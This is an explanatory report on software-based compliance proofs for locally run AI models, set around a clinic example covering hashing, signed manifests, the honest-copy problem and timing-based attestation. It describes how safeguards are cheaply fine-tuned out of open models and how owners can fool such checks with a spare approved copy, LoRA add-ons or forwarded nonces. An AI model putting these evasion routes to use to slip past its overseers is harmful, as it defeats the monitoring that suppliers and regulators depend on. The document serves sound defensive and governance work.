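# Periodic software-based compliance proofs for locally deployed AI models

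## What does it mean for a locally run model to prove compliance?

A periodic software-based compliance proof is a short report that a computer running an AI model sends at regular intervals to an outside party, as evidence that the model still meets conditions declared in advance. The proof is software-based because ordinary programs on the user's own machine produce it without using a key or measurement that the chip protects from the machine's owner. The outside party may be the company that supplied the model or a regulator, and it relies on the report because it cannot inspect the machine itself.

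### Why outsiders cannot see a local model

A local model is an AI model that runs on hardware its user controls, such as a laptop, phone or office server. Most of the model is a file of weights, the numbers produced by the developer's training run. If the developer publishes that file, the model is "open-weight", and anyone whose computer has enough memory can download, run and alter it. Quantization reduces the memory needed by storing each weight with less precision. *Local AI Governance* (Sokhansanj, 2025) describes models cut from 32 or 16 bits per weight to as few as 3, which lose some quality but still work well enough for typical uses.

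Open-weight models are not far behind the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that on 3 December 2026 the strongest of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the score that the best publicly available proprietary model had reached 93 days earlier. The largest open-weight models do not fit on an office machine, but Epoch AI (*Open-weight models*) reported in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year. One recent small model is Inkling 2 Mini, which Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) describes as small enough for a laptop. It has about 26 billion weights and uses 3 billion of them for each word fragment it produces, according to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling 2 Mini, Cutting-edge Performance for your Local Setup* (2026).

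When a company runs a model on its own servers, it can monitor usage, filter answers, fix flaws the day they are found and cut off customers who break the rules. It loses these controls once a user downloads the model, and the user can then retrain it without anyone outside knowing. Retraining is also cheap. Sokhansanj cites one group that removed nearly all the safeguards from a 70-billion-weight model for under $200, at 2024 prices. Another group got Llama 2 to comply with almost every request it had originally refused, using 100 training examples and an hour on a single consumer graphics card. Some users don't even need to retrain a model, because modified versions are free to download. Sokhansanj tried one, an 8-billion-weight version of Qwen3, and it gave explicit instructions for violent attacks where the other local models mostly declined. The test was informal, using a handful of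 prompts that readers can repeat at home, but it illustrates that you can tell little from a model's name and size about how a given copy behaves.

Regulators have a related difficulty, because most AI rules presuppose an identifiable company that operates the system. To learn whether a private machine is running an altered model, or using an unaltered one for a forbidden purpose, the authorities would have to monitor personal computers, which Sokhansanj considers impractical and a violation of individual rights. Licence terms are also hard to enforce, since developers usually do so by cutting off access, which they cannot do once the file is on the customer's disk. Such licences mostly depend on copyright, and it is doubtful whether copyright covers model weights at all.

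Suppose a small medical clinic runs a model with 8 billion weights on its own workstation to help with paperwork. At 4 bits per weight, the model file is about 4 gigabytes. The clinic chose a local model because its patients' records must not leave the building, which is one of the most common reasons for running models locally. The clinic and the company that supplied and configured the model have agreed on certain conditions, and once a day the workstation sends the company a report meant to show that those conditions still hold. The report should convince the supplier without including any information about patients.

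### Attestation, and how it differs from a signed statement

Attestation is evidence that a machine produces about its own state for someone elsewhere to check. *Remote Attestation* (Banks, Kisiel and Korsholm, 2020) uses the standard terms "prover" for the machine that has to show something about itself and "verifier" for the party that checks. With a local model, it makes sense to count the machine's owner as part of the prover. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), an architecture document from the body that standardizes internet protocols, calls the prover the "attester" and separates the verifier from the "relying party", who acts on the result. A relying party might be a hospital system that refuses to send health records to a computer that fails the check. In the clinic's case, the supplier is both verifier and relying party, and after a bad report it can withhold updates,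 support or the licence, but not the model.

The basic tool is the hash, a short value that a program computes from a file and that changes if any part of the file changes. The common method, SHA-256, yields 32 bytes however long the file is, so the clinic can send a fingerprint of its 4-gigabyte model in less space than this sentence takes up. On its own a hash is easy to reuse. A workstation that computed the right value on Monday could send the same 32 bytes for the rest of the year, whatever it was running by then. The verifier therefore sends a nonce, a fresh random number, and the exchange goes like this:

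1. The supplier picks a nonce N and sends it to the workstation.
2. The workstation computes H(N, W), the hash of the nonce together with the weights file W, and sends back the result.
3. The supplier computes H(N, W) from its own copy of the approved file and compares the two values.

An answer to one challenge cannot be reused for the next, because each challenge contains a different nonce. Banks and colleagues also describe protocols without a challenge, in which the prover sends a report at set intervals. These save a message, but the verifier then needs some other sign that the report is new, such as a trustworthy timestamp. In both designs, the evidence covers only the moment it was produced. Birkholz and colleagues point out that the machine's state can change immediately afterward, and that a protocol can only limit the evidence's age to what the verifier is willing to accept.

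A nonce prevents the workstation from reusing a stored answer, but it doesn't show that the approved model is the one in use. If the workstation keeps an untouched copy of the approved weights, it can compute a correct, fresh hash every day while the clinic's work runs on a different model. This is the honest-copy problem, and no choice of hash or nonce solves it.

The verifier also has to trust the program that does the hashing, because its output is worthless if somebody has tampered with it. A second program could measure the first, and a third could measure the second, but the chain has to stop somewhere. The last component, which the verifier must assume is sound before believing anything else, is the root of trust. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a computer whose read-only memory measures the program that starts the operating system, which in turn measures the operating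 system's core. Nothing measures the read-only memory, and the verifier accepts it because the manufacturer vouches for it. A software-only proof has no such component, so its root of trust is a program on the clinic's disk, which the clinic's administrator can replace.

An attestation differs from a person's signed statement. The clinic's manager could sign a form every month declaring that the approved model is in use. The form is useful because it names someone who is answerable if the declaration is false, but it provides no evidence about the machine. An honest manager can sign a false form because nobody told her that a technician had changed the file. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) defines a verifiable claim as a falsifiable statement for which people can bring evidence and arguments to bear on how likely it is to be true. The manager's form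 makes a claim, and an attestation is meant to supply the evidence for it.

A digital signature on a report shows that someone with the signing key approved those particular bytes. If the key sits in an ordinary file on the clinic's workstation, anyone with administrator rights can use it to sign whatever they like, so the machine's signed report is about as trustworthy as the manager's signed form. For this reason, Birkholz and colleagues note that in many uses of attestation the device's owner must be unable to extract the key.

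### Five kinds of declared constraint

"Compliance" covers very different types of conditions, and a method that works well for one may be useless for another. It helps to sort the conditions by what the evidence must be about. The clinic has agreed to one condition of each type.

| Kind of constraint | What the clinic has agreed to | What the evidence must cover |
|---|---|---|
| Identity of the weights | The workstation runs the approved 4-gigabyte file, unaltered | One file |
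| Configuration | The supplier's instructions and output filter are active, and the model has no tool for reaching the internet | Settings, and the programs that apply them |
| Measured behaviour | Given 200 test questions, the model declines to set a drug dose at least 195 times | The model's answers |
| Permitted use | Staff use the model to draft visit notes and letters, never to diagnose | What people do with the answers |
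| Exclusivity | No other model drafts the clinic's notes | Every device the staff could use |

Identity of the weights is the most exact of these and the easiest to state. But the 16-bit original and the 4-bit version of the same model are different files with different hashes, so an innocent conversion fails the check just as a malicious change does. The supplier therefore needs a reference hash for every version it is willing to accept.

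Configuration covers everything around the weights that shapes what the model does, including the standing instructions it receives before each conversation, the filter on its output, and the tools it can call. Users of an open model can rewrite those instructions freely, which Sokhansanj lists as another way around safety restrictions. Configuration also includes small add-on files. LoRA, a popular retraining method, changes only a small fraction of a model's weights, and people often distribute the result as a separate file that the software applies when it loads the model. The original 4 gigabytes of weights then still match their approved hash, even though the model behaves quite differently. A hash of the output filter's code can show that the filter is installed, but not that every answer passes through it.

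When the supplier measures behaviour, it checks how the model acts rather than which file is present. This is closer to what most people care about, but the evidence is statistical. A score of 195 refusals out of 200 questions is compatible with a true refusal rate of roughly 94 to 99 percent on similar questions, and it supports no conclusion about other kinds of questions. If the 200 questions never change, the clinic could prepare for them.

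Permitted use is even harder to prove, because it depends mostly on facts outside the computer. A paragraph listing a patient's symptoms and their likely causes might be a draft letter or a diagnosis, depending on what the doctor does next. Many licence terms depend on such facts. Sokhansanj quotes clauses against spreading lies and propaganda, and against imitating a person's voice or likeness to damage their reputation, where a breach depends on intent. A full log of prompts and answers would help a verifier judge, but the clinic would have to give patient records to the supplier, which would defeat the purpose of running the model locally.

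Exclusivity is the claim that there are no undisclosed runs, meaning uses of a model that leave no trace in the evidence. To establish it fully, the supplier would need evidence about the whole workstation, the other computers in the building and each doctor's phone. A report can be entirely accurate while undisclosed runs take place. The honest-copy problem is a failure of exclusivity, because the approved file is present, as the report indicates, but is not the one being used for the work. Suppliers who ask for proof of identity probably want exclusivity in most cases, and it would be better if contracts distinguished the two.

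### Three kinds of prover

How much a report is worth depends as much on who sends it as on what it contains.

An honest but careless prover intends to comply but sometimes fails. A technician at the clinic turns off the filter to trace a fault and forgets to turn it back on, or an automatic update fetches a newer version of the weights. Outsiders can also cause a lapse by replacing a legitimate model in a public repository with a malicious one, as Sokhansanj warns. Since the clinic's staff don't want to deceive the supplier, they don't interfere with the reporting program, and even a plain daily hash will catch a changed file.

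A covert adversary will cheat only if it is unlikely to be caught. Suppose the clinic could save $500 a month by switching to an unapproved model but would lose a $20,000 contract if the supplier found out. If the chance of detection is above 2.5 percent a month, the expected loss exceeds the savings. The evidence required from such a prover can be imperfect as long as it makes cheating too risky, and occasional surprise checks may do that better than predictable daily ones.

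A determined owner has full control of the machine and will put in whatever effort the deception takes. They can read any key stored on the disk, rewrite the reporting program, run it inside a simulated computer that shows it only approved files, or keep a second workstation in the next room.

Most attestation research does not cover an attacker who owns the device. Banks and colleagues list five types of adversary, from a remote attacker who infects a device over the internet to one who captures the device and modifies its hardware. They report that protocols generally assume there are no physical attackers, because defending against them is infeasible in most scenarios. That is a fair assumption for a sensor network, where the owner wants to detect malware and is on the same side as the verifier. With a local model, the suspect may be the owner, who has physical access to the machine, so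 the supplier is worried about the very attacker that the protocols exclude. Software-only schemes often also assume that the prover contacts no other device during the check, but a determined owner has no reason to respect that condition. Before relying on reassuring results from the older literature in the clinic's case, the supplier therefore needs to check which attackers those schemes were meant to stop.

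### Ethical runtime environments

Sokhansanj's "ethical runtime environment" is the closest proposal to a compliance layer specifically for local models. The software surrounds a model while it runs and keeps it within limits the user chooses. A therapist might set it to block content that could harm vulnerable patients, and a laboratory working on sensitive biology might have it log activity and monitor outputs. One component checks the model's integrity as it runs, to protect the user from a copy that someone else has maliciously altered. Another, the "ethical governor", shuts the model down when it exceeds the limits, unless the user explicitly allows it to continue.

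Sokhansanj's runtime environment is inspired by trusted execution environments, processor features that isolate code even from someone who controls the rest of the device. Sokhansanj notes that performance constraints limit the use of these features on local machines. The runtime environment keeps the idea of a protected space but not the protection against the owner, so users can configure, modify or disable it. This is deliberate, because Sokhansanj sees privacy and autonomy as the main benefits of local AI and thinks a mandatory restriction would undermine them. Adoption is meant to come from community norms and incentives, such as the paper's proposed safe harbours from legal liability. The environment is still a design sketch. Sokhansanj calls for lightweight open-source prototypes and identifies two obstacles, the extra load on memory and processor and users' reluctance to adopt tools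 that take technical skill.

A layer like this would help the clinic considerably if its staff were honest but careless. It could refuse to load a tampered file, or stop the model when an answer strays into dosage. Such a clinic is most likely to have lapses of this kind, and catching them immediately is better than having the supplier discover them a day later. But the supplier learns nothing from the layer, because it has no outside verifier, no nonce, and no reference values beyond the user's reach. The clinic could add a daily message reporting that the environment is on and all its checks have passed, but this would be useful only to a supplier who already trusted the clinic, because the person able to switch the environment off can also write the message.

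## What does a signed hash report show?

The clinic's supplier can assemble a daily report from a list of approved files, a nonce, a hash, a signature and a log. Free software exists for all of these, and the workstation needs no special hardware to use them.

### From a list of files to a signed report

The list of approved files, or manifest, gives each file's path and its hash, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes. The clinic's manifest would cover the 4-gigabyte weights file, the tokenizer (which splits text into the pieces a model processes), the supplier's instructions and the code of the output filter. The supplier signs the manifest with a key that never leaves its own offices, so nobody at the clinic can change the list without invalidating the signature. Each day then goes as follows:

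1. The supplier sends a nonce N.
2. For every file F on the manifest, the workstation computes H(N, F).
3. The workstation writes a log entry containing the date, the nonce, the new hashes and the hash of the previous entry.
4. It signs the entry with its own key and sends it.
5. The supplier checks the signature, recomputes the file hashes from its own copies, and confirms that the entry follows on from yesterday's.

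The workstation must hash the nonce before the file. SHA-256 processes its input in order and carries forward only a 32-byte intermediate value. If the nonce came last, the workstation could process the weights once, save the intermediate value, delete the file and still answer every future challenge. The workstation must also hash the nonce with the file's contents, not with the hash printed on the manifest. Otherwise, a machine that had kept only the manifest would pass.

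Chaining the log entries makes old ones hard to alter, because a change to one entry breaks its match with the next. This protection depends on someone outside the clinic having a copy. If the clinic held the only copy, its administrator could edit last Tuesday's entry, then recompute and re-sign everything after it in less than a second. The supplier prevents this by keeping each entry as it arrives.

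### How publishers sign model files

Model publishers already use signed manifests. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) sets out a common format from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. One signature covers the whole manifest, so a user checks the weights, configuration and tokenizer together. The signature is in a separate file, so the publisher does not have to repackage the model.

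A publisher can sign with a long-lived key or use Sigstore, an open-source signing service. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the service issues a certificate tied to the signer's identity and valid just long enough to sign one model. It then records the signature in a public log, which a company can check for models a rogue employee has released in its name.

NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. IBM and Cohere have since adopted model signing, according to OpenSSF's *2026 Q1 AI/ML WG and model signing project* (2026).

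Even when a model is signed, the software that serves it may not check the signature automatically. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* explains that the company's model-serving software compares checksums (plain hashes) automatically, but users must check the signature themselves by running several commands. An attacker who controls the download server can replace both a file and its published checksum, but cannot produce the publisher's signature. In *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, Kliukovkin (2026) likewise found that servers that download models at startup leave signature checks to be done manually. The time needed for hashing doesn't explain this, because hashing a model while it downloaded added less than 0.1 percent to the delivery time in Kliukovkin's measurements, although a separate pass afterward added up to 53 percent.

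### Sampling blocks or hashing the whole file

To avoid reading all 4 gigabytes for every report, the supplier could divide the file into about a million 4-kilobyte blocks and ask for a hash of the nonce together with a few hundred blocks chosen at random. Ateniese, Burns and colleagues developed this kind of spot check in *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession* for large archives held by an untrusted storage company.

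If a fraction p of the blocks has changed, n random samples all miss the change with probability (1 − p)^n, so they find it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. For p = 0.01 and n = 459, this is 1 − 0.99^459, or 99 percent. The size of the file hardly matters, and the same 459 samples would do for a model a hundred times larger. Small changes are a different story:

| Blocks changed, out of a million | Chance that 459 samples find a change | Samples needed for a 99% chance |
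|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 99% | 459 |
| 1,000 | 37% | about 4,600 |
| 100 | 4.5% | about 45,000 |
| 1 | 0.05% | 990,000 |

If only one block were changed and a fresh random sample were checked every day, the supplier would take about six years on average to find the change. Sampling works well against replacing the whole model, since a different model differs in nearly every block, and against retraining that alters most of the weights. But a single block holds about 8,000 weights at 4 bits each, and very small edits can matter. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) changed a model's answers to particular questions by altering a tiny part of its weights. They advise against sampling because it is weakest against the sparse edits that a careful attacker would make.

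The supplier should therefore have the workstation hash the whole file, which takes little time at this size. In *Sentry*, Gan and Ghodsi (2025) took up to 26 seconds to hash an 8.6-gigabyte model on an ordinary processor, depending on the hash function. At the slowest rate, the clinic's file would take about 12 seconds. A graphics card can hash many blocks in parallel, and theirs was up to 269 times faster than the processor. Gan and Ghodsi argue that users should ideally check a model every time they load it, because insiders have sabotaged models before.

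### What the report catches

A full daily hash detects any change to a listed file, even a single bit, as long as the reporting program computes and reports the hashes correctly. If a disk fault on the workstation corrupts the weights, the next report will not match, and the supplier can phone the clinic that day.

Corrupted and swapped downloads are just as easy to catch. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a model whose training relied on computers around the world that repeatedly downloaded the latest weights in pieces. After reassembling the pieces, each computer compared the file's SHA-256 hash with a reference value from the training nodes and discarded the file if the two differed. The operators had reason to run the check properly because they risked a penalty for submitting work done with the wrong weights. The clinic also has reason to run it properly when it wants the approved model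 and worries that it has received something else.

The report also reveals unauthorised edits by people who do not control the reporting software. For example, a receptionist with an ordinary user account might replace the instructions file with one that permits diagnosis. If the reporting program and its key belong to an administrator account, the receptionist cannot make the next report match the approved hash. This does not protect against anyone who obtains administrator rights, whether a technician or an intruder.

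### How a file inherits a test result

Before delivery, the supplier asked the model the 200 test questions about drug doses, and the model declined to answer 195 of them. Repeating the test every day would be slow. Checking a daily hash is quicker, and if it shows that the files are the same ones the supplier tested, the supplier can rely on the earlier score.

*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) examines when this inference is sound. A claim such as "this model declines to set doses" means that somebody tested a particular configuration and saw it decline, and that the system now in use is that configuration. The paper calls a claim "bound" if later users can reliably use the system's name to identify the one configuration that the testers examined, and "unbound" if they cannot. An unbound claim may be true of some configuration, but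 nobody can tell which one.

They study models that companies host online, where a model's name is a poor guide to the configuration being used. Over two months, they sent repeated, identical requests to six OpenAI model names and recorded the identifier OpenAI returned for the configuration behind each answer. They received between 37 and 223 different identifiers for each name, even for names that included a fixed date. A local model is easier to identify because its file stays the same until someone on the premises changes it, and its hash cannot come to refer to a different file.

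The weights are only part of a configuration, however. Ristea and Mavroudis also count the instructions, filters, inference settings and serving software, because any of these can change how the system behaves. If a technician at the clinic disables the filter, or raises the setting that controls how randomly the model chooses its words, the hash of the weights stays the same, but the score of 195 no longer describes the system. The context limit, which is the amount of text the model can take in at once, can also matter, because a program may drop the supplier's instructions from the start of a long conversation to stay within the limit.

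The supplier can put most of these items on the manifest if it ran the test with exactly the same set. But a technician can override a settings file by typing an option when starting the program, and a hash of the file won't show the override.

Quantization also breaks the link between the model a developer tested and the file a user runs. Developers usually test and sign the full-precision weights, while local users mostly run a smaller file that someone else made from them. An outsider could restore the link by repeating the conversion and checking that it yields the same bytes. Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded collections of models in GGUF, a popular format for local use, and 198 contained a model file. None of the 198 recorded enough about the conversion for an outsider to repeat it from the record alone, though 148 lacked only a record of the conversion software and how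 it was built.

The gap is fixable. Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight files from four collections whose publisher had disclosed more than most, but the disclosed information was enough to reproduce only one. After they supplied two missing details, a compiler setting that affects rounding and the precision used for each part of the model, seven of the eight files came out identical on a standard PC processor.

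A signature from whoever converted the model proves where the file came from, but not that the conversion was faithful. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposed a chain of signed records from the training data to each individual answer, with one record tying the quantized file to its original. That record would include the size of the rounding errors in each layer, so that a verifier could reject a file whose errors were suspiciously large. Liu and Tsai object that a small, targeted edit can keep the errors small enough to pass. Sharif's draft standard expired in October 2026.

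The clinic's supplier could more simply run the 200 questions on the 4-bit file itself and record that file's hash beside the score. The result then needs no link to the original. The hash doesn't improve the test, however, and it links a score to the file just as reliably when the questions were badly chosen.

### The honest-copy problem

A signed hash report doesn't show that the clinic is running the files on the manifest, because hashing a file and running a model are separate operations. This is the honest-copy problem. The reporting program reads the approved weights, while the program that drafts visit notes opens whichever file is named in its settings. The clinic could use a different model undetected with 4 gigabytes of spare disk space and a one-line change to those settings.

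If the weights are public, the approved file doesn't need to be on the workstation. Anyone with a copy can compute H(N, F), so the workstation could forward the nonce to a rented server and return the server's answer as its own. Keeping the weights secret would not help much, since the clinic has its own copy and can put it anywhere. The report shows only that someone with access to the approved bytes and the clinic's signing key responded after the supplier chose the nonce.

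Other kinds of checks have the same problem. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024), which concerns cryptographic proofs of test scores, distinguishes proving that a well-performing model exists from proving that customers are served by that model. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) raises the same difficulty for a developer who passes a check with one model and deploys another. One solution it suggests is to give the approved hash to the cloud company that runs the developer's computers, which would refuse to deploy anything else. That could work in a data centre because the cloud company is a third party that controls the machine, but the clinic controls its own machine.

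Checking the weights closer to the point of use leaves less opportunity to replace them after the check. Gan and Ghodsi's system hashes the weights after they reach the graphics card's memory, so nobody can swap the file on disk between the check and the loading. But they assume that the user running the check is honest, which is reasonable when the check is meant to protect that user. Kliukovkin also assumes that the machine is trustworthy, and acknowledges that other software on it could modify the files after verification. An owner who wanted to deceive the supplier could load the approved model, let the check finish, and then load another.

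The workstation's signature does not help either, because only hardware could keep the signing key from the owner. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) discusses signed, chained records that an AI system's own software keeps of its actions, and observes that in any such self-report "the witness is also the suspect." A valid signature does not show which model or filter was running at the time.

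Similarly, the chained log proves the order of its entries but not that the log is complete. Suppose a doctor drafts Wednesday afternoon's notes with an unapproved model, using a program that never writes to the log. Thursday's entry still contains the hash of Wednesday's entry, so the chain is unbroken. Numbering every answer, as Sharif proposes, would reveal that a numbered answer had been deleted, but not that an answer was never numbered. Even a much stronger proof about one computation does not rule out such undisclosed runs.

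These reports therefore do little to deter a covert adversary. A clinic running a different model can pass every check by keeping a copy of the approved one and pointing the reporting program at it. Hash reports, even if sent hourly instead of daily, don't raise the chance of detection toward the 2.5 percent a month that would make cheating unprofitable. But if a former employee later tells the supplier about the second model, the clinic can't easily call it an oversight, because it had to point the reporting program at the approved one.

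## Can software prove its own integrity by timing?

An administrator can falsify a hash report by altering the program that computes the hash. Timing-based attestation is designed to expose such alterations without special hardware. The verifier assigns a calculation that the genuine program can only just finish before a deadline, so a program that does extra work to hide an alteration should finish late.

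Two schemes established the approach. SWATT (2004) checks small embedded devices, and Pioneer (2005) checks PCs with Intel's Pentium 4 processor. Adrian Perrig helped design both and later worked on a version for graphics cards, described in *SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022).

### How a timed checksum works

The verifier has its own copy of what the checked memory should contain. A check goes as follows:

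1. The verifier sends a nonce and starts a clock.
2. A short routine on the machine uses the nonce to choose an unpredictable order in which to read the memory.
3. The routine mixes each value it reads into a running checksum, a number that depends on everything read so far and on the order of reading.
4. The machine returns the final checksum, and the verifier stops the clock.
5. The verifier accepts the answer if it matches its own calculation and arrived before the deadline.

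The memory includes the routine's own code, so editing the routine changes the checksum. A cheater can keep a clean copy of the edited part elsewhere and redirect reads to it, which is a small-scale version of the honest-copy problem. But the cheater can't predict which reads will touch the edited part, so the altered routine must test every address before reading it. If the honest routine uses 20 instructions per read and the test adds two, the altered routine takes about 10 percent longer, and a one-second check finishes about a tenth of a second late.

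A cheater might instead run an altered routine in one part of memory and have it read a complete clean copy in another. Designers counter this by mixing the addresses of the data being read and the instruction being run into the checksum. Ivanov and colleagues found that the instruction's address gives no protection on a graphics card, because an altered routine can substitute the expected address without taking longer. Their routine instead uses the current checksum to rewrite some of its own instructions as it runs, so a cheater would have to keep making matching changes to both the altered routine and the clean copy.

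SWATT reads a device's whole memory, which takes too long on machines with a lot of it. Pioneer times only a small routine. Once the routine has passed, it hashes the program the verifier wants to check and starts that program itself. This last step would be valuable to the clinic because, if a routine known to be genuine loaded and started the approved model, the check would cover the model in use at that moment, which a signed hash report cannot do.

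### What the deadline depends on

The verifier can set a useful deadline only if it knows how fast the machine could answer, so it needs the exact hardware specifications. For SAGE, these are the graphics card model, number of cores, memory layout and clock speed. A chip faster than the verifier assumed would leave time to cheat before the deadline.

The routine must also be as fast as possible, since anyone who finds a quicker version can use the saved time to hide changes. Ordinary programming tools produce much slower code. When Ivanov and colleagues wrote their checksum directly in the card's machine code, it ran about 230 percent faster than the version from NVIDIA's own assembler at its highest optimization setting. If a verifier had based its deadline on the slower version, a skilled cheater would have had most of the run to spare.

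The verifier measures the response time from its own end, so the measurement includes the time messages spend travelling. The link has to be short, or at least steady enough for the verifier to subtract the travel time. The machine must also compute the answer itself. If it can pass the nonce to a faster computer and get the answer back before the deadline, the verifier is timing that computer instead.

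### The 2009 dispute

*On the difficulty of software-based attestation of embedded devices* (Castelluccia, Francillon and colleagues, 2009) challenged schemes that rely on tight deadlines and schemes that rely on leaving no free space for malicious code. It presented two general classes of attack. One reuses fragments of legitimate code already on the device, so the attacker has to leave very little foreign code where a check might find it. The other compresses the legitimate contents of memory to make room for malicious code. The paper also examined SWATT and a related family of schemes.

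Perrig and Leendert van Doorn, another designer of both SWATT and Pioneer, published a rebuttal. The two sides could argue about whether a particular attack beat a particular routine, but this could not settle whether timing checks work in general. Even if one attack was too slow, a better one might finish in time, and nobody had proved a minimum time for these routines. In *TRUSTCHECKPOINTS*, Doku and Dinda (2025) call the early schemes largely heuristic because they set no formal limit on how much work an attacker can hide.

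Some of the critics turned to hardware. In 2012, El Defrawy, Francillon and colleagues, two of whom had co-written the 2009 paper, wrote that earlier software-based techniques "lack concrete security guarantees" and proposed adding a small amount of hardware support to cheap embedded devices. Designers who stayed with software made the known attacks harder. SAGE, for example, fills the unused part of its checked region with pseudo-random values, which a cheater cannot usefully compress.

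### A minimum time that can be proved

Most theoretical results about running time would not help a verifier. They typically describe how the time grows with input size and leave out constant factors, so they cannot exclude a program 10 percent faster than the best known one. Other results give a minimum that no real program reaches. Every honest machine would miss a deadline set at that minimum, and a later deadline might leave time for a faster program that cheats. Gligor and Woo (2019), in *Establishing Software Root of Trust Unconditionally*, therefore looked for a calculation whose best program provably takes exactly the minimum time and memory.

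They chose a randomized polynomial. Let v₀, v₁, …, v_d be the words of memory to check, and let p be a large prime number. The verifier sends k random numbers r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, together with a random number x, all smaller than p. The machine must return

C(v) = (v₀ ⊕ s₀) + (v₁ ⊕ s₁)x + (v₂ ⊕ s₂)x² + … + (v_d ⊕ s_d)x^d (mod p),

where each s comes from the verifier's random numbers:

sᵢ = r₀ + r₁(i + 1) + r₂(i + 1)² + … (k terms, mod p).

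The operation ⊕ compares two numbers bit by bit and gives a 1 wherever they differ. "Mod p" means the remainder after dividing by p.

For example, suppose p = 11, x = 2, k = 2, r₀ = 4 and r₁ = 3, and the memory holds the three words 5, 3 and 6. The values of s are 7, 10 and 2. Combining them with the memory gives 5 ⊕ 7 = 2, 3 ⊕ 10 = 9 and 6 ⊕ 2 = 4. The sum is 2 + 9 × 2 + 4 × 4 = 36, and the machine returns 36 mod 11 = 3. If somebody had changed the middle word from 3 to 2, the sum would have been 34 and the machine would have returned 1.

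With so small a prime, two different memories will often give the same answer. In general, the chance of a match is at most 1/(p − 1), which for a 64-bit prime is less than one in ten billion billion. The random s values make even a stretch of zeroed memory contribute something unpredictable. Any k of them are independent, so knowing a few does not help a cheater guess the next.

The machine can evaluate the polynomial by Horner's rule, which starts with the last coefficient, then repeatedly multiplies by x and adds the next coefficient. In the example, (4 × 2 + 9) × 2 + 2 = 36. Other methods can sometimes be faster in remainder arithmetic, but Gligor and Woo proved that Horner's rule is the only optimal program if time and memory must both be as small as possible. Their proof applies to a theoretical computer with the kinds of instructions that real processors have.

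Doku and Dinda quote the resulting bounds for a correct evaluation as at least k + 22 words of working memory and at least (6k − 4) × 6d clock cycles, except with probability at most 3/p. For k = 64, a size that Gligor and Woo found practical on ordinary hardware, the bounds are 86 words and about 2,280 cycles for each word of memory checked. Both bounds must hold at once, because programs can often save time by using more memory, or save memory by taking more time. If the machine has only the minimum space and answers in the minimum time, it has no spare cycles for extra instructions or spare room for hidden code.

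A correct answer that arrives on time then shows that the machine's memory and registers contain "all and only" what the verifier chose to put there. Gligor and Woo call the result unconditional because it needs no secret key or special chip and assumes no limit on the attacker's computing power.

The proof still assumes that the verifier connects to the machine locally and that the attacker can change software and firmware but not hardware. Gligor's follow-up paper, *What's Necessary to Establish Malware Freedom Unconditionally?*, adds that the conclusion holds only if the machine cannot secretly obtain the answer from a powerful remote system within the allowed time. The attacker may therefore have unlimited computing power, provided that it is too far away to return the answer in time.

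An attacker can also cheat using components inside the machine. Disk and network card controllers have their own processors and memory, so one could do part of another's calculation or restore hidden code after the check. Gligor and Woo therefore require the verifier to test all of them at once, with none finishing before another has started. A hostile program might also schedule an interruption that lets it take over just after the correct answer has gone out, so the check has to establish that the machine switched off such interruptions beforehand.

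### A prototype on the verifier's desk

Doku and Dinda built the first working system based on these results, for a small single-board computer with an ARM processor. The device restores a saved snapshot of its memory and then evaluates the polynomial over 192 kilobytes of fast memory on the processor chip, reading all of it 500 times in random order. To survive, an intruder must move some legitimate content to slower memory outside the chip and fetch it back during every pass. A separate microcontroller, connected by a serial link, times the whole run.

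A clean check took about 9.6 seconds, with a standard deviation of only 0.185 milliseconds over 50 runs. When Doku and Dinda simulated an intruder that swapped a single word to main memory in each pass, the check took about 4 milliseconds longer. Swapping to a faster region added only about 1 millisecond. These delays are just 8 and 2 millionths of a second per pass, and the timing link itself could vary by several millionths, but repeating the pass 500 times made the intruder detectable. Two of their three statistical rules sorted every run correctly, and the third raised a false alarm on 9 percent of clean runs in the harder, 1-millisecond case.

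The clinic's weights take up about 21,000 times as much space as those 192 kilobytes. If the time scaled in proportion, one pass over 4 gigabytes would take about 7 minutes and 500 passes more than two days. The real times on this device would be longer. Doku and Dinda measured a single pass over 4 gigabytes of main memory at about 28 minutes, so 500 passes would take about ten days.

These sums don't predict what would happen on the workstation. Its processor is much faster than the prototype's single small core, and a more precise clock would reduce the number of passes needed. Scaling the sums also wouldn't account for the workstation's spare memory. The method works because anything that doesn't fit in the checked memory has to go somewhere slower. If the workstation has 32 gigabytes of memory, 28 gigabytes of equally fast space remain beside the weights, and the verifier would have to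 check or fill all of it, along with the graphics card's memory.

Doku and Dinda avoid most of the waiting by timing only the small fast memory. The code that passes this timed check then hashes the main memory at ordinary speed and wipes the unused part. The length of the check therefore need not rule it out for the clinic.

The bigger difficulty is that Doku and Dinda's verifier physically holds the device, so it can fix the processor's clock speed, let the chip cool, power off other components and trust the serial link. They also expect modern PCs to be harder to check than their ARM board, because the manufacturer's firmware, which outsiders cannot inspect, can interrupt the processor.

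### SAGE times a graphics card from inside the same computer

The clinic's model probably runs on a graphics card, so SAGE is closer to its situation. Ivanov and colleagues tested it on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre card. They designed the checksum to occupy every core and as many registers (the fastest storage on the chip) as possible, so that a cheater would have no spare capacity to use.

The best version of the checksum took 0.4941 seconds on average. Ivanov and colleagues set the alarm threshold at 0.4964 seconds, 2.5 standard deviations above the average. They then added a single do-nothing instruction to the checksum's main loop, and the fastest run took 0.4966 seconds, just over the threshold. They estimate that about one honest run in 200 would also exceed the threshold, in which case the verifier repeats the check.

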